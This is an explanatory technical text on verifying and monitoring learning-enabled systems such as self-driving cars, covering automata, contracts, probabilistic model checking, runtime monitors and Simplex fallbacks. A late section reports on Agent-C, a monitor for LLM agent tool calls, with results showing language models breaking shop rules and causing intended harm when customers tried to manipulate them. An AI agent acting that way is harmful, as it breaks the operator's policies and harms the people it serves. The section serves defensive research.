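Part of their case against deterministic proofs has weakened since 2023. They wrote that methods based on bounds could handle up to about 10,000 hidden units, but verifiers have since proved properties of VGG-16, which has millions. Their argument about the environment applies to networks of any size, because even a faster verifier needs a set of inputs to check, and nobody can list every image that a road might produce.

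The statistical guarantee is similarly limited, because it holds only if the recorded frames represent those the car will encounter, and no proof about the network can establish that. Even if they do, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is high for a detector that processes 10 frames a second, since it allows an average of one wrong answer every 100 seconds. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that the detector's failures may coincide with failures elsewhere in the system. In that case, engineers need a separate estimate for the current frame, not just an average over all frames.

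## Proving the system safe around an unpredictable component

Engineers can prove a car safe without proving that its detector is right about every frame. In the proof, they replace the detector with a model that may do anything within stated limits, such as answering at any moment between 50 and 200 ms after it receives a frame. They then prove that the rest of the system keeps the car from hitting a van whatever the model does. This model, called a non-deterministic abstraction, leaves out how the detector works and how likely each answer is.

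As with any nondeterministic model, a safety proof also holds for the real system if the model includes everything the real detector can do. The model may also include behaviour that never happens, so a collision in the model can be a false alarm. Looser limits on the detector's behaviour in the model are easier to justify but make safety harder to prove.

### A timed automaton of the car

Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, proposed a way to describe systems of this kind. A timed automaton is a graph of states and transitions with a finite number of clocks, which all run at the same speed. A transition can require a clock to be within certain limits, and it can reset a clock to zero. Larsen, in *UPPAAL in a Nutshell*, describes a tool that models a system as a network of timed automata running side by side. A small model of the car needs four of them:

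| Part | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Camera | Stores a new frame every 100 ms in place of the old one |
| Van | Comes into view 30 m ahead at any moment |
| Detector | Takes the newest unprocessed frame when it is free and finishes after 50 to 200 ms; if the frame shows the van, it either reports or misses it |
| Planner and brakes | Make the brakes take hold within 100 ms of a report |

A clock t starts when the van comes into view. At 15 m/s, the car has 750 ms before the brakes must take hold, so the requirement is

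G (if the van is in view and the brakes have not taken hold, then t ≤ 750 ms).

If the detector never misses the van, the longest delay is 600 ms and the requirement holds. If it may miss the van once, the model contains this run:

1. The van comes into view just after the camera has stored a frame.
2. Almost 100 ms later, the detector becomes free and starts on that frame, which doesn't show the van.
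3. At about 300 ms, it starts on a newer frame and misses the van.
4. At about 500 ms, it starts on another frame, and at about 700 ms it reports the van.
5. The brakes take hold at about 800 ms, and the car hits the van at 3 m/s.

The earlier calculation allowed three misses because it assumed that the detector starts on every frame as soon as the frame arrives. This is true only if the detector always finishes within 100 ms. With that limit, even four misses are acceptable, since the longest delay is 100 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 700 ms.

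The run also shows that trying only the slowest times isn't enough, because a slower detector can sometimes make the car brake earlier. If the detector had become free slightly later in step 2, the next frame, which showed the van, would already have arrived. The detector would have started on that frame, and the brakes would have taken hold almost 200 ms sooner.

### How a model checker explores the automaton

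A model checker is a program that searches all the behaviour of a model. It can't try every moment at which the van might appear, because time is continuous and there are infinitely many. It works instead with zones, which are sets of clock values described by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. With one miss, the values of t develop like this:

| Event | Possible values of t (ms) |
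|---|---|
| The detector starts on a frame that shows the van | 0 to 300 |
| It misses the van | 50 to 500 |
| It starts on the next frame | 100 to 500 |
| It reports the van | 150 to 700 |
| The brakes take hold | 150 to 800 |

The last range extends beyond 750 ms, so the requirement fails, and the checker can trace the steps back to produce a run that violates it. If no zone violates the requirement, the checker continues until it finds no new zones. The search always ends because the automata compare clocks only with fixed whole numbers, so the checker can treat all clock values above the largest of these numbers as equivalent.

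According to *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013), Alur and Dill proved that a program can always determine whether a timed automaton can reach a given state. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

### When distance and speed are part of the model

The timed automaton contains no distances, because the 750 ms limit already accounts for them. That limit assumes a speed of exactly 15 m/s. At 16 m/s the car needs 21.3 m to brake, which leaves about 540 ms. Engineers model such variation directly with a hybrid automaton, in which quantities such as distance and speed can change at different rates or follow differential equations.

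Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998) that reachability becomes undecidable if a timed automaton gains a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause. No algorithm can then give the right answer for every such automaton. Stopwatches arise naturally in models of real-time systems. For example, a model that tracks how much processor time the detector has used must pause the count whenever the brake task pre-empts the detector.

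Engineers can still prove that a particular car is safe despite undecidability. They can calculate an upper bound instead of the exact set of possibilities, as the response-time formula does for pre-empted tasks. They can also restrict the model. In a rectangular automaton, each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits, such as a distance that grows by 14 to 16 m every second. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that requirements in temporal logic remain decidable for initialised rectangular automata, in which a quantity is reset whenever its rate limits change.

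A time limit helps too. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata without the restarts, as long as no quantity decreases. The distance the car can travel in the 750 ms before braking fits this restriction because it never decreases.

### A contract for the detector

Engineers can state the limits on the detector as an assume-guarantee contract. It lists the conditions that a component needs and the properties that its output then has. The car's detector might have this one:

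| Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|
| The van is within 35 m and nothing hides it | The detector misses a van within 30 m on at most three frames in a row |
| It is daylight, without fog or low sun | The reported distance is within 1 m of the true one |
| The camera delivers a frame every 100 ms, and no other task uses the detector's processor | Each list arrives within 100 ms of its frame |

The planner also has a contract. It must brake for any van reported within 31 m, because the detector may report a van at 30 m as 31 m away. If the brakes take hold within 100 ms of a report, the longest delay is 100 + 300 + 100 + 100 = 600 ms. The car travels 9 m in that time and needs another 18.75 m to stop, so it stops at least 2.25 m before the van.

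This proof uses only the contracts and the brakes' deceleration, not the network's weights. If engineers retrain the detector, they have to show that the new version meets the same contract, but they don't have to repeat the rest of the proof. Showing that a detector meets its contract still requires evidence from real driving.

### Contracts around foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models and models that interpret images. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda for cars, drones and robots that contain them. In their design, the foundation model helps produce an explicit description of the objects in a scene and the relations between them, and other software reasons about that description. Contracts cover the boundary between the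 model and that software. The researchers don't try to prove the foundation model itself correct.

Zheng and colleagues want such a contract to specify not only the format of the data but also units, coordinate systems, the period for which a result is valid, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it should be reliable. When those conditions are not met, the component should report "unknown". The car's planner can then slow down, whereas an empty list would give it no reason to.

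Written contracts alone don't guarantee safety, so Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check that each component's guarantees satisfy the next component's assumptions and that the data mean the same thing in both. Suppose the detector measures distances from the camera, while the planner measures them from the front bumper, 2 m further forward. The detector reports a van 30 m from the bumper as about 32 m away. The planner treats this as the distance from the bumper and doesn't brake, although each component meets its own contract.

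The conversion from network output to description can also lose essential information. If the network leaves a pedestrian out of the scene, all the later reasoning may be formally correct but based on a scene without her.

The agenda suggests using foundation models to draft contracts, provided that independent tools and people check the drafts. It doesn't include a proof of a complete system, and it lists combining contracts with probabilistic perception as an open problem. Joseph Sifakis, a pioneer of model checking, was more pessimistic about the general approach. In *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), he wrote that intensive research had failed to produce automated methods for deriving a system's properties from those of its components with reasonable effort. A short chain of delays like the car's is easy to add up by hand, but components that influence one another in a loop are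 much harder to analyze.

### Combining chance with open choices

No test can show that the detector will never miss a fourth frame, so engineers may prefer to calculate how likely a long series of misses is. But they may have no reliable probabilities for the processor's delays. A Markov decision process can contain both kinds of uncertainty. It consists of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probability of every possible next state. A rule called a scheduler picks the actions. Once the scheduler is fixed, every outcome has a definite probability, so the worst-case probability of failure is

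P_max(failure) = the largest value of P(failure) under any scheduler.

A program can calculate this backwards from the end. If V(s) is the worst-case probability of failure from state s, then V is 1 in a collision, 0 once the car is safe, and otherwise

V(s) = max over actions a of [sum over next states s′ of P(s′ given s and a) × V(s′)].

In the car, chance determines whether the detector misses a frame, and the scheduler picks the delays. Suppose the detector always finishes within 100 ms, so the car can tolerate four misses. After five misses, the longest delays add up to 800 ms and the car hits the van. With the shortest delays, it would stop in time even after six misses. The worst-case scheduler always picks the longest delays, so P_max is the probability that the detector misses the van in all of the first five frames.

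### Five missed frames in a row

Suppose the detector misses the van in 5% of frames. The probability of missing five particular frames in a row depends on how the misses are related:

| Relation between misses | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05⁵ | About 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8 | 0.05 × 0.8⁴ | About 0.02 |
| Fully dependent: if one frame fails, all five do | 0.05 | 0.05 |

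All three detectors have the same miss rate, so a test that only counts missed frames can't distinguish them. Yet the collision is about 65,000 times as likely when misses persist as when they are independent. Every row uses the same model of the brakes, the planner and the delays, and each calculation is correct, but a row's result applies to the car only if that row describes the real detector.

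As in road tests, it is usually wrong to assume that consecutive frames are independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a recorded drive in which a detector lost a vehicle for three time steps and then found it again. Suppose a tracking program puts the probability that the vehicle exists at 99.9% before the gap. That probability falls to 11% if the program treats the misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, but only to 87.5% if it allows for persistent misses.

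In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect on collisions.

A tracking program can bridge short gaps by storing earlier detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At a 5% miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ if the misses are independent, but about 0.003 if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. The tracker reduces the risk in both cases, but far less when one miss makes the next more likely.

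The relation between misses can also change with the conditions. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes that a safety case use a separate formula for each condition to relate single-frame errors to dangerous sequences of errors. Rain, for instance, can cause a series of errors in the estimated position of an oncoming car, which may lead to a dangerous left turn.

### Getting the probabilities from data

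Engineers have to estimate even the miss rate for a single frame. If a detector misses 5 of 100 independent test frames, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At the upper end, five independent misses in a row are almost 60 times as likely as at 5%. Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, warn that using single estimates in such models can lead to invalid engineering decisions. Their method carries the confidence intervals through the calculation and collects more data if the result is too uncertain to show whether the system meets its requirements.

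Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, apply a similar idea to automatic braking with YOLO11, an object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA:

1. They drive a simulated car towards a stationary one 500 times at constant speed, which gives 181,000 detection results at known distances.
2. They divide the distances into ranges and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. To be 95% confident in 20 ranges at once, they would need 99.75% confidence in each.
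3. They widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a range.
4. A model checker calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision over all schedulers and all probabilities in the intervals.

They then let the braking system act in another 500 simulated runs, each starting at 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability, or 30% to 38% for the probability of a safe run. For every width of distance range they tried, their calculated limits contained the whole interval for safe runs. The limits from an older method that used single estimates never contained the true value.

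The guarantee depends on step 3 widening the intervals enough, which Cleaveland and colleagues assume but do not prove. Their model also makes the chance of a detection depend only on the car's current state, not on whether the detector missed the previous frame, so it can underestimate the risk if low sun spoils five frames in a row. Engineers could add the sun's position or the previous detection result to the state, but they would then need enough data for every combination.

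### Statistical model checking

If a model is too large to search completely, engineers can run it many times with random choices and count the failures. This is statistical model checking. To estimate a failure probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need at most

n = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

independent runs. For an accuracy of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs, however large the model is. Rare failures take far more. To show that a failure has a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷, engineers need about 10 million runs without one.

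As in scenario-based testing, the confidence statement accounts only for sampling error. The 95% interval from the 500 braking runs in CARLA therefore applies to the probability of a crash in the simulator, not on a real road.

Random simulation also needs a rule for every choice the model leaves open, such as drawing each delay uniformly from a range. In the run that ended in a collision at 800 ms, the detector became free just before a new frame arrived and was then close to its slowest three times in a row. Random draws would rarely produce that combination, but an exhaustive search always finds it. Statistical model checking therefore estimates the failure probability for one way of drawing the delays, and that probability can be much lower than P_max.

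### Large models and missing details

The car's four automata are easy to search, but each added component multiplies the number of states, a problem called state explosion. Ten components with 20 states each have up to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, combinations, before the checker considers clocks or interleavings. Zheng and colleagues divide the proof into contracts mainly because they consider a single faithful model of a complete learning-enabled system generally intractable.

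A faithful model also has to include every event that matters. Sifakis argues that the number of potentially critical events grows very rapidly as a system becomes more complex and more open to its surroundings. He cites a list of 28 skills that a self-driving car needs, including responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. It seems to him an insurmountable problem to turn such skills into precise properties, so he recommends formal verification for small systems, where it is practical. The braking chain is a small system, and the search found a collision that the hand calculation had missed.

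Even a small model can differ from the car in a part that nobody thought uncertain. Suppose worn tyres reduce the car's deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s², which increases the braking distance from 18.75 to 22.5 m. After the permitted delay of 600 ms, the car has only 21 m left and hits the van at about 4 m/s, although the detector, planner and processor all met their contracts. Engineers can catch some such differences while the car is in use, for instance by measuring its deceleration every time it brakes.

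## What a runtime monitor can and cannot detect

A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports whether a stated property holds. A simple example is a program that measures a car's deceleration every time it brakes. A model checker examines every run of a model, but a monitor examines only the run in progress, so it needs no model of the system and can watch a component whose inner workings nobody understands. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) shows how to generate a monitor automatically from a formula in temporal logic.

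### From a formula to a monitor

Suppose the car must brake within 0.3 seconds of every new obstacle in the detector's list. If the monitor takes a sample every 0.1 seconds, the car must be braking in the sample that contains the new obstacle or in one of the next three:

G (new obstacle → brake or X brake or XX brake or XXX brake).

The arrow means "implies", and X means "in the next sample".

At any moment the monitor has data about only the beginning of the run. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

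- true, if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it
- unknown, in all other cases

The table applies these verdicts to a short run. It also includes a weaker requirement, which covers only the first obstacle.

| Time (s) | New obstacle | Braking | Verdict for the first obstacle | Verdict for every obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
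| 0.0 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.1 | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.2 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | True | Unknown |
| 0.4 | No | No | True | Unknown |
| 0.5 | Yes | No | True | Unknown |
| 0.6 | No | No | True | Unknown |
| 0.7 | No | No | True | Unknown |
| 0.8 | No | No | True | False |

The requirement about every obstacle can't become true during a drive, because another obstacle could still appear. It becomes false at 0.8 seconds, when the time allowed for the second obstacle runs out.

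Bauer and colleagues construct the monitor in six steps:

1. Write down the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a graph of states that reads an endless run and accepts it if the run keeps returning to certain marked states.
3. In each automaton, find the states from which at least one endless continuation leads to acceptance.
4. Make these the accepting states and let the automaton read finite runs. It now accepts the run so far if some continuation would satisfy its formula.
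5. Convert each automaton into an equivalent one that is in only one state at a time.
6. Run the two together and merge states that behave alike. The verdict is false if the formula's automaton rejects the run so far, true if the negation's automaton rejects it, and unknown if both accept it.

The monitor for the braking rule has only five states. In one, no obstacle still requires a response. In three others, the car has three, two or one samples left to brake, and in the last, it has broken the rule. The monitor reports a violation at the first sample that makes one certain. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues avoid one of the two exponential steps by computing states only when a run reaches them.

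Counting samples works because they come at regular intervals. For events that can happen at any moment, *Monitoring of real-time properties* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) uses the same three verdicts with a timed logic.

### Requirements that no finite run can settle

A runtime monitor cannot determine whether the detector meets a requirement to deliver infinitely many lists over an endless run, and so never stop for good. The detector may stop after delivering a million lists or start again after an hour of silence, so the verdict is unknown after every finite run. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

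Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if, after any finite run, at least one continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. All safety properties are monitorable. Engineers can therefore make the detector's requirement monitorable by adding a time limit, such as requiring a new list at least every 100 ms.

A monitor may never reach a verdict on a particular run, even if the property is monitorable. Suppose the car must either stay in manual mode forever, or be in manual or automatic mode until it parks. The monitor reports true when the car parks and false if the car is in neither mode before then. A car that drives in manual mode forever satisfies the requirement, and one that drives in automatic mode forever violates it, but the monitor reports "unknown" throughout both runs. If the requirement is a safety property, however, an endless run without an alarm does satisfy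 it.

Zheng and colleagues add that some properties engineers can prove at design time are hard to monitor in practice. Some depend on physical quantities that no sensor measures, and others take too long to evaluate while the machine is running. For example, the car can only estimate its true distance from the nearest obstacle.

### Detecting a violation and preventing one

A monitor that can stop a program can prevent some violations as well as report them. Schneider proves in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor whose only response is to halt the program can enforce only safety properties. It must decide from a single run, without information about the future or about what the program might have done instead. It also can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program may stop before that step. Such a monitor can enforce the rule that a program never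 sends a message after reading a file, but it can't ensure that every customer who pays eventually receives the service, because halting the program would only prevent delivery.

A halting monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the wait continues. If the rule limits program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

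Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within 3 time units. A monitor can't enforce this by halting the system, because the event that breaks the rule is a tick.

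The braking rule has the same form as the delivery rule. At 0.8 seconds in the example, the monitor can report that the car has failed to brake in time, but stopping the planner would not have applied the brakes.

More powerful monitors can edit the program's actions by suppressing them or inserting others. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that such monitors can enforce every reasonable property in a class they call infinite renewal properties, which includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. For example, a monitor can hold back the steps of a transaction until the program has completed them all, and then release them together.

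Holding actions back is much less useful in a car, because delaying a brake command can make it miss its deadline. But inserting actions can help. If the planner hasn't braked 0.2 seconds after a report, the monitor could send its own brake command before the deadline. This would enforce the braking rule if the monitor has control of the brakes and they respond within the remaining 0.1 seconds.

### Measuring the margin

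A verdict of true or false doesn't distinguish a car that stops 5 m from a van from one that stops 5 cm away. Signal temporal logic applies temporal formulas to quantities such as distance and speed, and it gives each formula a numerical margin. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The basic rules are:

- The margin of "the gap is more than 1 m" is the gap minus 1 m.
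- The margin of "always" is the smallest margin at any moment in the period.
- The margin of "at some moment" is the largest.
- The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger.

Suppose the car must always stay more than 1 m from the van, and the measured gap between them in four samples is 12, 7, 4 and 2.5 m. The margins are 11, 6, 3 and 1.5 m, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, 1.5 m. The verdict stays the same as long as every distance measurement is wrong by less than 1.5 m.

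If a formula requires both a gap of more than 1 m and a deceleration of more than 4 m/s², which margin is smaller depends on the units. Engineers therefore have to scale the margins before comparing them, for instance by dividing each by the typical error of its sensor.

### Predicting a violation

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the car breaks a rule. A predictive monitor forecasts the next few seconds and calculates the margin in advance, but its forecast may be wrong. Conformal prediction turns past forecasting errors into a limit on the next one. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) combines it with signal temporal logic and cites earlier work in which researchers trained a model to predict the margin directly. For a model of that kind, the calibration works as follows:

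1. Engineers record n drives that they didn't use to train the predictor.
2. For each drive, they subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. A large positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They choose an acceptable error probability δ, sort the n results from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ in the list. Its value is the correction c.
4. On a new drive, the monitor subtracts c from the predicted margin and raises an alarm if the result is not positive.

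The guarantee is

P(actual margin ≥ predicted margin − c) ≥ 1 − δ.

With 99 drives and δ = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m and the monitor predicts a margin of 3 m on a new drive, it can report a margin of at least 1.8 m. If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds for any predictor, but a poor one needs a large correction and causes many false alarms.

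A small error probability δ requires many drives, because k can't be larger than n. For δ = 5%, 19 drives are enough, but a δ of one in a million requires 999,999 drives.

The guarantee is also an average over all drives. If low sun affects 5% of them, the predictor could be badly wrong on every one of those drives and still meet a 95% guarantee. The guarantee covers only one prediction per drive, but a monitor that makes 10 predictions a second makes 600 a minute. To cover them all, engineers can calibrate on the largest error in each recorded drive, which makes the correction larger.

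As with road tests, the guarantee weakens when the mixture of conditions changes. Suppose the error exceeds c on 4.5% of drives in normal light and 54.5% of drives in low sun. The overall rate is 5% if low sun affects 1% of drives, but 14.5% if it affects 20% of them in winter. The monitor can also change the conditions. If the car slows down at every alarm, its drives no longer resemble those that engineers recorded without the monitor, so they have to recalibrate the monitor with the complete system.

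### Monitoring the network itself

A monitor can check the network itself instead of the car's behavior. For example, a novelty detector can compare the network's internal values for each frame with those for the nearest training examples, and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

An activation-pattern monitor records which of a network's units are active. Engineers choose a group of units, run the network on its training frames and store the pattern for every frame it handles correctly. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm if the new pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of units. With 40 units there are about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, so a million stored patterns cover less than one in a million of them. If the monitor tolerates differences in up to two units, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns. This reduces false alarms but also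 makes the monitor accept more patterns that never appeared in training.

False alarms are a serious problem because most frames are familiar. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones. At 10 frames a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 1 in 500 alarms is real. The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row, but this delays its response by 0.2 seconds and helps much less if false alarms come in bursts.

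Conformal prediction can limit a monitor's false alarms. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites several methods that use it to detect outliers and unfamiliar inputs. Engineers score familiar frames that they kept out of training, then set the threshold so that a new familiar frame's score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This calibration uses only familiar frames, so it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar frames the monitor misses.

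No method can remove that difficulty entirely. Let a be the probability of an alarm on a familiar frame and m the probability of a missed alarm on an unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar frame then causes an alarm with probability 1 − m. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that a familiar frame and an unfamiliar frame fall in the same set of images, whichever set one chooses. The frames that cause an alarm are one such set, so (1 − m) − a can't exceed V, and therefore

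a + m ≥ 1 − V.

If familiar and unfamiliar frames look alike often enough that V is 0.7, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 30%. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate then misses at least 25% of unfamiliar frames, however much data its designers collect.

If the two kinds of frame never look alike, V is 1 and a perfect monitor exists, but engineers who have only familiar frames can't identify it. Every practical monitor also accepts some images that nobody has recorded, and these may include images of the next new kind of trailer.

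### Delays, lost messages and clock errors

A monitor is also a real-time program, and its alarm may come too late. Suppose the detector reports a van 0.2 seconds after it comes into view at 30 m. The braking rule allows another 0.3 seconds. The monitor may then wait up to 0.1 seconds for its next sample and need 0.01 seconds to compute the verdict, and an emergency brake may take 0.1 seconds to respond. The car starts braking 0.71 seconds after the van comes into view, just within its limit of 0.75. If the detector had missed one more frame, the total would be 0.81 seconds, and the car would hit the van at about 3 m/s even though the monitor worked correctly.

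The monitor also competes for processor time. If it has a lower priority than the detector, a detector that runs too long delays the alarm that should report the overrun.

Lost messages can cause both missed violations and false alarms. If the report of an obstacle never reaches the monitor, the monitor can't raise an alarm when the car fails to brake. If the message that the brakes are on is lost, the monitor raises a false alarm. Numbering the messages lets the monitor detect a gap, but it still needs a rule for what to report. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for runs that are only partly visible. One of them means that the outcome is unknown but that the monitor will never be able to report a violation. An engineer could make the car slow down on that verdict, because waiting for more data would never produce an alarm.

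Clock errors can make it uncertain whether a deadline was met. If the detector and the brakes run on computers whose clocks may differ by 0.02 seconds, a measured delay of 0.31 seconds could actually be 0.29. With a deadline of 0.30 seconds, the monitor can confirm a violation only when the measured delay is above 0.32 seconds, and compliance only when it is below 0.28.

When events happen on several processors, their order may depend only on timing. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) uses a logic in which engineers first state which actions are independent. If the camera and the radar start up independently, runs that differ only in which is ready first count as equivalent. The monitor gives the same verdict for all equivalent runs. It can be extremely large, because its size grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials as the formula becomes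 more deeply nested. The engineers must also be right about which actions are independent. If they declare gear and velocity messages independent, the monitor can't detect the mismatches that the order of those messages caused in Autoware.Auto.

### Errors that the monitor shares with the detector

The braking rule applies only when the detector reports an obstacle. If a van blocks the road but the detector's obstacle list is empty, the car satisfies the rule without braking, and the monitor raises no alarm before the crash. A rule about the measured gap fails in the same way, because the car calculates the gap from the same list.

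The detector returns an empty list both for an empty road and for a road with a van it has missed. A monitor that receives only this list must give the same verdict in both cases, whatever formula it checks, so it either misses the van or raises a false alarm on every empty road. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that a monitor is valid only if the data representing the physical world are correct.

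A monitor can detect some additional errors by comparing object lists over time. For example, it could check that an object within 30 m does not vanish from the list while the car is driving towards it. This would catch a van that the detector reports in one frame and misses in the next, but not one that it never reports. In the Tempe crash, the system repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, and a monitor that counted such changes could have raised an alarm.

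To catch a van that the detector never reports, the monitor needs another source of data, such as a radar, that rarely fails in the same situations as the camera.

### Checking the actions of software agents

Software agents are easier to monitor in one respect. A language model agent acts by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund, and a monitor can usually delay a call while it checks the rules. In Basin and colleagues' terms, tool calls are actions that the monitor can prevent.

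Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks sequences of tool calls. One of its rules for a shop states that before an agent looks up an order, it must have identified the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C works as follows:

1. While the model is writing a tool call, Agent-C reads the call and looks up any data the rule needs, such as the owner of the order.
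2. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver checks whether the extended record can still satisfy the rules.
4. If it can't, Agent-C makes the model go back and write a different call.
5. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C issues an error message that has no effect on the shop's data.

The test in step 3 is close to the three-verdict scheme because Agent-C rejects a call only if no continuation could satisfy the rules. With commercial models that don't expose all their token probabilities, Agent-C requests a complete new call instead of correcting part of one.

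Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules written in its own language, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy. The table gives results for the shop with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It covers 115 ordinary tasks and 17 in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules, with three trials of each.

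| Monitor | Ordinary tasks: followed the rules | Ordinary tasks: completed within the rules | Hostile tasks: followed the rules | Hostile tasks: caused the intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |

DynaGuard missed violations when it let the agent look up orders without first identifying the customer. The agent also completed far fewer tasks with DynaGuard than without a monitor, which suggests many false alarms. The higher rate of harm with DynaGuard is weak evidence, because the difference is about one task in 17.

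More capable models also broke rules when nothing checked their calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's rules in 93% of ordinary tasks but only 23.5% of hostile ones, and it caused the intended harm in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it broke no rules and completed 80.5% of the ordinary tasks, up from 76.5%. But Qwen3-32B completed slightly more of the airline's ordinary tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

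The 100% scores are not very surprising, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks its formal rules, and the tests measured compliance with the same policies. The proof doesn't show that the rules express what the shop wanted. Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate written policies into Agent-C's language, but Agent-C would enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly. The rules in these tests also apply only to tool calls, so an agent that follows them all can still give a customer false information in its reply.

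With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 without a monitor, and the solver could take up to two minutes for each check. A customer may accept that delay, and an order record doesn't change much while the solver runs, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 1.8 km during a two-minute check.

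## Handing control to a verified fallback

An alarm about a faulty planner helps only if something else can take control, because halting the planner doesn't apply the brakes. Engineers therefore pair a learned component with a simpler controller that they can verify, and switch to that controller while it can still keep the machine safe.

Lui Sha, who pioneered this design, explains it with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program work on the list under a time limit. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks in a single pass that the items are in order. If the fast program runs out of time or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so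 the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

It is hard to check whether a driving command is correct, so Sha proposes checking the state it would lead to. If the simple fallback controller could still recover from that state, the command is safe to carry out, even if it isn't a good one.

### The Simplex architecture

This design is called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In a car, it would work as follows:

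1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as an acceleration.
2. A decision module calculates which states the car could reach before a switch could take effect.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the car safe from all of those states, the module passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.
5. When the car is well clear of danger, the module may return control to the learned controller.

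The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still succeed. If the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², a car with speed v and a gap d to a stationary van is in this set when d > v² ÷ 12, the distance the car needs to stop. At 15 m/s, that distance is 18.75 m. Engineers have to verify the decision module, the fallback and this set, but not the learned controller.

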